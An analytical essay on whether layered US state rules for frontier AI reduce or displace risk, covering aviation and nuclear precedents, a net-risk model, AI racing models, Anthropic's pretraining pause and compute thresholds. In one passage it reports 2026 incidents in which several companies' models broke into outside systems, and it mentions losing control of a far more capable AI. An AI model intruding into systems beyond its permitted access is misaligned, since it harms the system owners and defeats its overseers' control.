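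| Incident reporting | Faults that appear in use | The company doesn't notice the fault, or hides it |
| Whistleblower protection | Dangers that managers conceal | No employee knows, or those who do stay silent |
| Liability | Carelessness that could lead to an expensive lawsuit | Nobody can trace the harm, or the company can't pay |
| Limits on deployment | Dangers someone has already found | Nobody has found the danger, or the limits don't cover internal use |

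When California, New York and Illinois all require a safety framework, they in effect require the same layer three times. If a company's framework misses 20 percent of dangers, all three states receive a document with the same gaps. The repetition has some value, since an official in one state may spot a problem that another overlooked, or enforce the rule when another doesn't. It also adds little burden if the company can reuse the document. But it adds much less protection than three different checks would.

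An outside evaluator and a liability rule are two layers. An evaluator with poor tests may approve a dangerous model, but the prospect of a lawsuit still gives the company a reason to be careful. A company close to bankruptcy may not fear lawsuits, but this doesn't stop the evaluator finding a flaw. Suppose the evaluator misses 20 percent of dangers and liability fails to prevent half of them. If these failures are independent, only 10 percent get past both. Even a weak layer is worth having if it fails for different reasons. (They won't be entirely independent, because a danger that nobody has imagined will escape the evaluator and won't worry the company's lawyers either.)

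Medicines regulation combines layers in this way. Companies must test a drug in trials before selling it, and regulators collect reports of side effects afterwards. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of including no cases. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect, and regulators can spot the pattern even if doctors report only some of them. Evaluations and incident reports could complement each other similarly for AI, as long as the first incidents are small enough to learn from. Incident reports would come too late if the first incident were a pandemic that a model had helped someone start.

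Whistleblower protection can also strengthen the other layers, which can all fail if a company misleads its auditor, its insurer and the state. A company is less likely to do so if any of several hundred employees might safely expose it. CSIS lists New York's RAISE Act as one of the few frameworks without such protection.

Legislators have found it much harder to require outside evaluation than to require developers to publish a framework. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, pre-release checks in the three states therefore depend mainly on the developer's own assessment.

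### What happened in aviation

Commercial aviation has many layers of regulation and has become much safer. Governments certify aircraft, license pilots and inspect airlines, and in many countries a separate body investigates accidents. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that the worldwide risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement.

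Some layers catch hazards that inspectors would probably miss. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes an airline crew that landed on a taxiway by mistake in 2017. The crew reported it under a programme that doesn't punish honest errors, and investigators learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so they could correct the hazard before it confused another crew. The FAA also requires airlines to run their own systems for finding and reducing risks, which it describes as a layer on top of its oversight.

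It is much harder to show how much of the improvement came from regulation. The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and credits a safety programme run jointly with the industry, along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) put the fall at 73 percent. Airlines adopted the programme's recommendations voluntarily, so even the programme's share of the gain was not simply due to binding rules.

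The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, has audited national regulators since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* shows far fewer fatal accidents than projected from the lowest accident rate of 1975–99, and ICAO credits the audits "together with other contributing factors". But flying was already becoming safer before the audits. By the MIT figures, the risk per boarding fell 3.7-fold between 1968–77 and 1988–97, and 6.1-fold between 1988–97 and 2008–17. The faster improvement is consistent with the audits having helped, but much of the later improvement would have happened anyway if the earlier trend had continued.

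Comparisons between countries have similar problems. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports ICAO's finding that countries' scores for safety oversight correlate with their accident rates, but countries with good regulators also tend to be richer, with newer aircraft and better airports. In the MIT study, the least safe group of countries had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest group. The study grouped countries by their safety records, so a large gap was inevitable.

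Layered oversight very probably deserves some of the credit for aviation's safety record, although nobody has isolated its effect. Aviation regulators can also learn from minor incidents because airlines fly similar aircraft millions of times a year. AI regulators lack this advantage, since developers may replace a model within months.

### When extra checks backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the danger. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises his three reasons:

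- **Shared failures.** The new safeguard may fail from the same cause as the old ones.
- **Shirking.** People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too.
- **Overcompensation.** People take more risks because they feel safer.

Norman illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have done better, though a small group might have missed the mistake too. He adds a fourth problem, that dedicated workers get around safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open locked doors.

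All four problems could arise with AI. A state official may read a safety framework less carefully because an auditor will read it later. A company may release a model sooner because the auditor approved it. Engineers with a deadline may move their work to a system with less monitoring.

How much this matters depends on how strongly people respond. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a small change in this assumption reverses the result. If each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value, a larger force does much better. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

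| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. Bunn finds this implausible, because many facilities worldwide have large guard forces. More guards can also make new precautions possible, such as a rule that nobody enters a sensitive area alone. But he agrees that theory can't settle the question, and suggests measuring the effect with mock attacks. A regulator could similarly plant a known flaw in a test model and record which checks find it.

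Later theoretical work is divided. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows mathematically that free-riding can make a system with more checkers less reliable, but only if each checker cuts back enough to outweigh the benefit of having more of them. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article in the journal that published Sagan and Bunn overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. These papers support giving each checker a distinct job and holding someone responsible for it, but none shows that AI rules have reached the point where another layer does harm.

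Adding layers also adds complexity, which causes problems of its own. Downer points out that backups need a mechanism to decide which component has failed, and that this mechanism can't have endless backups of its own. If an outside evaluator calls a model dangerous and its developer disagrees, an agency or court has to decide, and its mistake could undo the work of both. Warnings can also become so frequent that people ignore them. The FAA found that alarms meant to stop aircraft from flying into the ground went off unnecessarily so often that pilots were becoming less sensitive to them. In that case another layer, the airlines' shared safety data, revealed the cause and led to fewer false alarms.

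### Nuclear power

Nuclear power may show how strict safety rules can increase harm. Coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, mostly through air pollution. If safety rules make reactors so expensive that electricity companies burn coal instead, the rules could cause more deaths than they prevent.

O'Keefe and Frazier use nuclear power as an example of costly regulation. They cite *A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017), which estimates that strict quality standards account for 23 percent of what a nuclear plant spends on concrete and 41 percent of what it spends on steel. If a plant spends $100 on concrete, $23 is due to the standards, and ordinary concrete would have cost $77. The standards therefore raise the cost of concrete by about 30 percent and the cost of steel by about 70 percent.

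The price difference for the material itself can be even greater. Wald, writing in the Breakthrough Journal, cites a 2022 estimate of $527 per cubic metre for nuclear-grade concrete and $352 for ordinary concrete. Builders have to mix nuclear-grade concrete more precisely, so that it doesn't crack, and reinforce it with much more steel.

But these percentages are a poor guide to the total burden. Dawson and Sabharwall estimate the extra cost of concrete and steel at about $74 per kilowatt of capacity, or about 1.5 percent for a plant that costs $5,000 per kilowatt. This figure leaves out the standards for pumps, valves and other equipment, and the cost of redesigning a plant when rules change during construction. O'Keefe and Frazier cite research that attributes a large share of the growth in nuclear costs to increasing and changing safety rules. But regulation may not be the whole explanation.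 *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study of five decades of American data, recommends that engineers rethink how they design plants.

Cheap gas also hurt the nuclear industry. Dawson and Sabharwall blame the early closure of American reactors on low electricity prices, which followed a boom in gas production after 2006. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, concludes that even if electricity prices included the climate damage from fossil fuels, new reactors would need much lower construction costs and expensive gas to attract investors. Safety rules are one reason construction costs so much, but these findings suggest that relaxing the concrete and steel standards alone would not have saved the industry.

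The standards also protect against serious failures, which could release radiation over a wide area. Dawson and Sabharwall want a cost-benefit analysis of the standards and say the burden should be reduced if nobody can justify it. Their figures concern how strict the standards are and don't show that having several layers is a mistake. A single demanding standard can make a product unaffordable, while several cheap checks of different kinds may hardly affect its price. For AI, the equivalent danger is a rule that makes well-guarded models so expensive or restricted that users switch to less guarded ones.

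### Whether AI rules have changed developers' conduct

So far, the clearest effect of the AI laws is on what companies publish. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework, which SB 53 required, shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. TensorFeed, a technology site, reports that OpenAI published a similar document in May 2026, and that both companies also keep voluntary policies they can revise whenever they like. The documents required by law are harder to weaken quietly. But Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and already had a voluntary safety policy, so a new document doesn't necessarily mean new precautions.

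According to CSIS, the state bills that became law mostly reflect what leading companies already did, while more demanding proposals failed, which is a reason to expect only small changes. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague alignment. It criticizes the law for having companies state what they intend to do without verifying that they do it.

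One alleged breach shows how a published framework could still matter. The blog Control Plane Labs calls OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 the first test of SB 53 and claims the company failed it. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The accusation is not a legal finding and may be wrong, but if it is right, the state could seek a fine.

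Other effects may be out of public view. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California receives regular risk assessments from large developers. A company might fix a problem to avoid describing it to the state, and outsiders would never know.

Developers have also accepted outside testing without a law requiring it. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier. CSIS discusses these agreements alongside the White House's growing concern about Anthropic's Mythos model, at a time when officials were considering a compulsory review. The prospect of regulation may have encouraged the companies, but so may the wish to win government customers or avoid a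 scandal. It is similarly hard to tell why companies disclosed incidents in 2026. California began requiring some incident reports to the state in January, but the companies may have published their accounts for other reasons.

Harm could even increase along with paperwork. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies can comply more fully while the harm moves elsewhere or becomes better hidden. The paper offers no data, so this argument needs testing. A good test would record how often a risk assessment or an outside evaluation led a company to delay or change a model, and whether this became more common after a law took effect. Nobody has published such figures for the frontier AI laws.

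Several duties that seem most likely to change conduct, including the Illinois audits, have not started yet, so most of the evidence so far is about published frameworks, in which developers describe their own precautions.

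## Working out whether total risk rises or falls

Nobody has measured how much the frontier AI laws reduce risk at the developers they cover, or how much work they push to other developers. But a simple model can show how large each effect would have to be for total risk to rise. The inputs below are illustrative numbers, not estimates.

### A simple model of net risk

The model has five quantities:

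- *h*₀ is the risk per unit of AI activity before the rules.
- *h*ᵣ is the risk per unit at covered developers once they follow the rules.
- *h*ᵤ is the risk per unit at uncovered developers, if their systems are as capable as the covered ones.
- *d* is the share of activity that the rules displace to uncovered developers.
- *k* is the capability of the displaced work relative to the work it replaces.

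Covered developers keep a share 1 − *d* of the activity, so total risk after the rules is

(1 − *d*)*h*ᵣ + *d* × *k* × *h*ᵤ

The rules raise total risk only if this exceeds *h*₀. That can happen only if *k* × *h*ᵤ is greater than *h*₀ and the displaced share is greater than

(*h*₀ − *h*ᵣ) / (*k* × *h*ᵤ − *h*ᵣ)

Let *h*₀ = 1. Suppose the rules cut risk at covered developers by 30 percent (*h*ᵣ = 0.7), while uncovered work is equally capable (*k* = 1) and 50 percent riskier than work was before the rules (*h*ᵤ = 1.5). If a tenth of the activity moves, total risk is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.78, so displacement shrinks the reduction in risk from 30 percent to 22 percent. Total risk rises above its old level only if more than 37.5 percent of the activity moves.

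If the displaced work is only half as capable (*k* = 0.5), each unit carries a risk of 0.75, so total risk stays below 1 even if everything moves. But if the rules are weak (*h*ᵣ = 0.95) and uncovered developers are three times as dangerous (*h*ᵤ = 3, *k* = 1), total risk rises above 1 once 2.4 percent of the activity has moved.

The table gives the displaced share above which total risk rises.

| Risk at covered developers (*h*ᵣ) | *k* × *h*ᵤ = 0.75 | *k* × *h*ᵤ = 1.5 | *k* × *h*ᵤ = 2 | *k* × *h*ᵤ = 3 |
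|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (weak rules) | Never | 9.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | Never | 37.5% | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| 0.50 (strong rules) | Never | 50.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

If a rule halves the risk from developers who comply, total risk rises only when more than a fifth of all activity moves to developers three times as dangerous as the compliant ones were before the rule. Much less displacement is enough to make a weak rule harmful, so the rules most likely to backfire are burdensome ones that reduce risk only slightly.

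Economists have measured displacement in mortgage lending, which gives a comparison for these shares. Shadow banks' share of American home-purchase loans rose by about 28 percentage points after 2008. If regulation caused 60 percent of that rise, it moved roughly 28 percent of banks' original business to shadow banks. A shift that large would make some of the rules in the table harmful but not others.

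The value of *k* depends on the type of danger. For the most serious kind of cyberattack, it was close to zero for Kimi K3 but much higher for GLM-5.3, which came out about a month later. An estimate of *k* can therefore go out of date within weeks.

The model also assumes that all the activity continues somewhere. If a share *x* stops, covered developers keep only 1 − *d* − *x*, and total risk is lower, but so are the benefits of the work.

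### Judging one more layer

A legislature rarely chooses between all the rules and none. It usually has to decide whether to add one more.

Suppose existing rules have brought *h*ᵣ down to 0.70 and displaced 5 percent of the activity. A new audit requirement would lower *h*ᵣ to 0.65 but raise displacement to 10 percent. With *k* = 1, whether total risk rises or falls depends on how dangerous the uncovered developers are.

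| Risk at uncovered developers (*h*ᵤ) | Total before the audit rule | Total after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.740 | 0.735 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.785 |

The audit rule lowers total risk slightly in one case and raises it in the other. The two effects balance when *h*ᵤ is 1.6.

Even where the audit rule does harm, total risk remains well below 1, so a set of rules can be worth having when its latest addition is not. This is the most defensible version of the argument about cumulative burden, and evidence that the rules as a whole reduce risk doesn't refute it.

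The case against the audit rule also depends on where the displaced work goes. Suppose *h*ᵤ is 2 and, as before, 5 percent of the activity moves, but the further 5 percent that covered developers lose stops. Total risk is then 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.685, and the audit rule clearly reduces it.

### Developers who can cause a catastrophe alone

In the model, risk is proportional to activity, which is a reasonable assumption for harms such as faulty medical advice. This assumption can be badly misleading when a single developer could cause a catastrophe, because the number of capable developers then matters more than how much work each one does.

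Suppose five covered developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 percent. Rules that lower each developer's chance to 1.4 percent bring the total down to 6.8 percent. But suppose the rules also lead some engineers to start uncovered companies, each with a 1 percent chance. Three such companies bring the total back to almost 9.6 percent, and a fourth takes it to 10.5 percent.

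Those four companies might do only 1 percent of the industry's work, so anyone who measured displacement by share of activity would conclude that hardly any had occurred. The simple model can reproduce the result only if *h*ᵤ is about 40, a value few people would think to try.

This is probably the most serious way that a small amount of displacement could outweigh a large reduction in risk. It can happen only if a small company has a system capable of catastrophe. Few small companies can afford to train one from scratch, but some could adapt a strong open-weight model.

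### Displacement that would have happened anyway

Only activity that moves because of the rules belongs in *d*. Suppose covered developers do 100 units of work when a law takes effect and uncovered developers do 20. A year later, uncovered developers do 30. If they would have reached 28 without the law, the law displaced only 2 of the 10 extra units.

The size of the displaced share can determine whether a weak rule appears to raise or lower total risk. With *h*ᵣ = 0.95, *h*ᵤ = 3 and *k* = 1, a displaced share of 10 percent gives a total of 1.155, so the rule looks harmful. If the share is 2 percent, the total is 0.991 and the rule looks slightly beneficial.

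Chinese open-weight models are the most likely source of this error. They pose a real risk, but most of it would exist even if California and Illinois had not passed their laws.

### How rivals respond in a race

Rules can also change how uncovered developers behave, which affects the risk from all their work, not just the work that moved to them. Suppose uncovered developers already do 30 units of work for every 100 at covered developers, with *k* = 1 and *h*ᵤ = 1.5. Total risk before the rules is 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.45. If the rules lower *h*ᵣ to 0.7 and displace 5 percent of covered work, the total falls to 1.19. If uncovered developers also copy some of the new precautions and *h*ᵤ falls to 1.2, the total is about 1.09. If they instead cut corners to take advantage of covered developers' delays and *h*ᵤ rises to 2, the total is about 1.37. The rules would increase total risk if *h*ᵤ rose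 above 2.24.

Game theorists have studied which response is more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the winner's precautions matter. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

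Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The rival holds back as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the lead exceeds the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

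The paper has no regulator, but it is easy to add one to this example.

| Rule | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 40% |
| Useless paperwork that costs the leader 0.1 of its lead | 0.4 | 60% |
| The same paperwork for both teams | 0.6 | 40% |
| Minimum safety of 0.8, leader only | 0.5 | 50% |
| Complete safety, leader only | 0.7 | 30% |
| Minimum safety of 0.8, both teams | 1.0 | 0% |

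Paperwork for the leader alone does harm because it shrinks the leader's lead, and a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. A minimum safety level of 0.8 for the leader alone lets the rival win with safety just below 0.5. Requiring complete safety from the leader does better, because it slows the leader so much that the rival can win while taking more precautions. When the minimum applies to both teams, the rival can't get ahead by skipping precautions the leader must take, so the leader can use its whole lead to take precautions.

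Armstrong and colleagues also find that having more teams usually increases the danger. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and μ is the greatest possible capability. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. This supports the view that concentration reduces racing.

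Their most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. With two teams and the same values of μ and *e*, disaster becomes 67 percent likely if the teams know each other's capabilities. For laws that make companies publish what their models can do, the relevant comparison is usually between private and public knowledge, because real companies know a good deal about their own systems. In a later model, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, public knowledge is usually less risky than private knowledge. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, although those that discover they are close take many more risks.

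### When a safety rule is worth its cost

Forcing every developer to be careful can delay something valuable. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) try to identify when the delay is worth it. In their model, an unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever approach earns more.

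Consider a short race in which the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize, and each earns an average of *G* per round. Two unsafe developers finish faster but may lose everything, so each earns *s*(1 − *p*)*G*. They would do better if both were safe whenever *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But an unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize and earns 2*s*(1 − *p*)*G*, while the safe rival earns almost nothing. Adding up what each approach earns against both kinds of rival, safety spreads only if *G* exceeds 3*s*(1 − *p*)*G*, or

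*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent. A safety rule makes developers worse off below 33 percent, and above 78 percent they choose safety without one. Regulation helps only between these limits, where developers would prefer everyone to be safe but competition leads them to be unsafe. This range widens as the number of developers grows.

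Both limits depend on questionable assumptions. The lower limit counts only the developers' payoffs. If each setback also did bystanders harm equal to ten times what a safe developer earns, safety would be better for society whenever *p* exceeded about 4 percent. The upper limit assumes that a safe developer gets nothing even if its unsafe rival fails. If the safe developer won the prize in that case, safety would spread once *p* exceeded about 54 percent.

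Han and colleagues get different results for long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize. Developers in these races tend to act safely anyway, and heavy monitoring can discourage them from taking useful risks. The AI industry's leaders seem to be in a short race. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

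In the model, losing current income also hardly deters an unsafe developer in a short race, even if the loss continues for the rest of the race. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the prize the leading laboratories hope to win, whereas a power to block a release or a training run would threaten that prize.

### When slowing a careful leader helps

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a leader shouldn't always keep its lead as long as possible, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. The paper models two states that compete to use a risky technology and gradually learn how to make it safer. Each can wait, use a weak version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster harms both states.

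A laggard with little chance of winning waits, so slowing the leader can increase the danger by giving the laggard a better chance. But a laggard that is fairly capable and desperate to win may use a technology it barely understands. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version of the technology it understands better.

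An experiment supports part of this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to players' positions in the race and their opponents' behavior. But the findings are weak evidence about real companies because they came from exploratory analysis of a short game in which unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk.

Safety research can also raise total risk in the model. In one numerical example with low enmity, Stafford and colleagues find that both sides use their most powerful version at every stage if each use has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, both wait at first. Research that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because each use would be safer but both sides would use their most powerful version more often.

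*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar but weaker effect among companies. In its model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each laboratory's research adds to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy them all, but finishing early makes a laboratory more likely to win a commercial prize. When safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

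A loss of that size could determine whether the audit rule raises or lowers total risk. Suppose covered developers respond to the rule by working faster, which cancels 30 percent of its benefit. The rule then lowers *h*ᵣ from 0.70 to 0.665 instead of 0.65. With *h*ᵤ = 1.5 and displacement still rising to 10 percent, total risk rises from 0.740 before the rule to 0.749 after it. Without the faster work, the rule would have reduced total risk slightly.

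Gan also estimates what happens if one of three laboratories slows down alone. At full speed, all three spend half their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If a common rule makes all three cut their research as much, it falls to 6 percent. One laboratory slowing down alone therefore achieves about 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

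In Gan's model, after a small cut by one laboratory, rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is relatively small. The exact percentages also depend heavily on the assumed starting risk.

Gan disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about slowing one laboratory, mainly because they differ on where the danger comes from. If only the first powerful AI matters, slowing the most careful developer may let a careless one win the race, but slowing any laboratory removes some risk directly if every laboratory's work adds to the danger. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the second view is at least partly right, because several companies' models broke into outside systems without anyone having won a race. The first view may be closer to the truth for a danger such as losing control of a far more capable system.

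In both models, a rule that binds every serious competitor is better than one that binds only the leader. The American frontier laws come fairly close to binding every serious American competitor, since all the leading American laboratories are above the thresholds. They bind Chinese developers much less, so the hardest question is how an American rule affects the race with China.

### The case against deregulating to win

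Many American politicians and companies think safety rules would help China win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is the only goal. It depends on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them:

- **A lead gained by deregulating will last.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.
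- **Regulation slows innovation.** He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can direct investment towards better products. His example is environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.
- **Moving faster makes a country safer.** Abiri argues that without safeguards, AI would first help adversaries spread disinformation, later make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually lead countries to deploy systems nobody can control.

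If every country follows the same reasoning, each removes its safeguards and none gains a lasting advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably leave less time for research on controlling AI, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

Abiri's point about short leads is strong. If Chinese developers can match an American advance within months, a rule that delays American companies by a few weeks sacrifices little lasting advantage. But fast diffusion also limits what the rule can achieve, because safeguards at covered developers then mostly delay the risk. In the net-risk model, fast diffusion means *k* is close to 1, which makes any displacement more harmful.

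His claim about innovation is weaker. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that these generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding fits the low carbon leakage in Europe, but it doesn't show that regulation usually speeds up innovation. The fall in new apps after the GDPR is evidence that a digital rule can do considerable damage.

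The third assumption is the most important, and the racing models only partly support Abiri. They predict that unrestrained competition increases danger, but some also predict that restraint by one side can make things worse. His argument is stronger against people who would give up safety rules for any gain in speed, but someone who accepts the present rules and doubts the value of the next one can agree with most of what he says.

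### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how little time one company may gain by slowing down alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's disclosure that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

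No law required this, so it is not evidence of how companies respond to regulation. But a rule that bound only Anthropic might have had a similar effect.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still use existing models to develop better methods for the next training run.

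Making companies wait before using a new model for their own AI research would do more. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effect of such waits.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
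|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all office work | 126 days to superintelligence |

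The estimates for the waits assume that they continue throughout the period of rapid progress. Each improved model has to wait, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. But research continues on the best model already in use, which is usually only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

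The six-week delay is estimated to set Anthropic back only two or three days, which makes its restraint less likely to backfire. If the company were three months ahead of a less careful rival, losing six weeks would use up almost half its lead, but losing two or three days would use up about 3 percent. A loss that small would give the rival little new reason to cut corners.

For the same reason, the delay gives governments and other companies hardly any extra time, so its value depends mostly on what Anthropic does during the six weeks. Better protection against theft could matter a great deal, because a thief who copied a frontier model would have all its capability (*k* = 1) and no obligation to keep its safeguards.

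Losing customers to less careful companies could cancel the safety benefit of a delay, but the loss would have to be large. Suppose Anthropic does 20 percent of frontier work at a risk of 0.9 per unit, and its rivals do the rest at 1.1. Total risk is 1.06. If releasing a new model six weeks late lowers Anthropic's risk to 0.85, total risk rises only if more than 4 percent of all frontier work, a fifth of Anthropic's business, moves to the rivals. A six-week delay seems unlikely to drive away that many customers.

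Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much slowing down is enough. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he wants an international agreement. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies similarly warn that competition puts intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They want the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

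No one knows yet whether Anthropic's rivals will copy the delay or exploit it. Amodei disclosed the delay only on 30 November, and the six weeks aren't over.

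## Ways to keep the protection and reduce the burden

Regulation pushes risk toward less scrutinized actors only if every step in the argument holds, so a legislature can intervene at several points. It can spare small firms the cost of compliance, monitor more of the developers the rules don't cover, stop states from requiring the same work twice, make compliance cheaper, or make the rules harder to escape. Each option gives up some protection or shifts the burden to someone else.

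### Thresholds that go out of date

Compute thresholds keep most small firms outside the rules. According to Caputo (2025), this used to work well because developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining. Regulators could therefore roughly predict a model's abilities from the computation that went into it, and could put the duties on the big companies best able to bear them. Caputo also saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

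Figures from Anthropic suggest that it has ended. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply there notes that the strongest Claude models may still have used more. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under the state laws, but the duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover most of the models it releases.

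In 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that relying only on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

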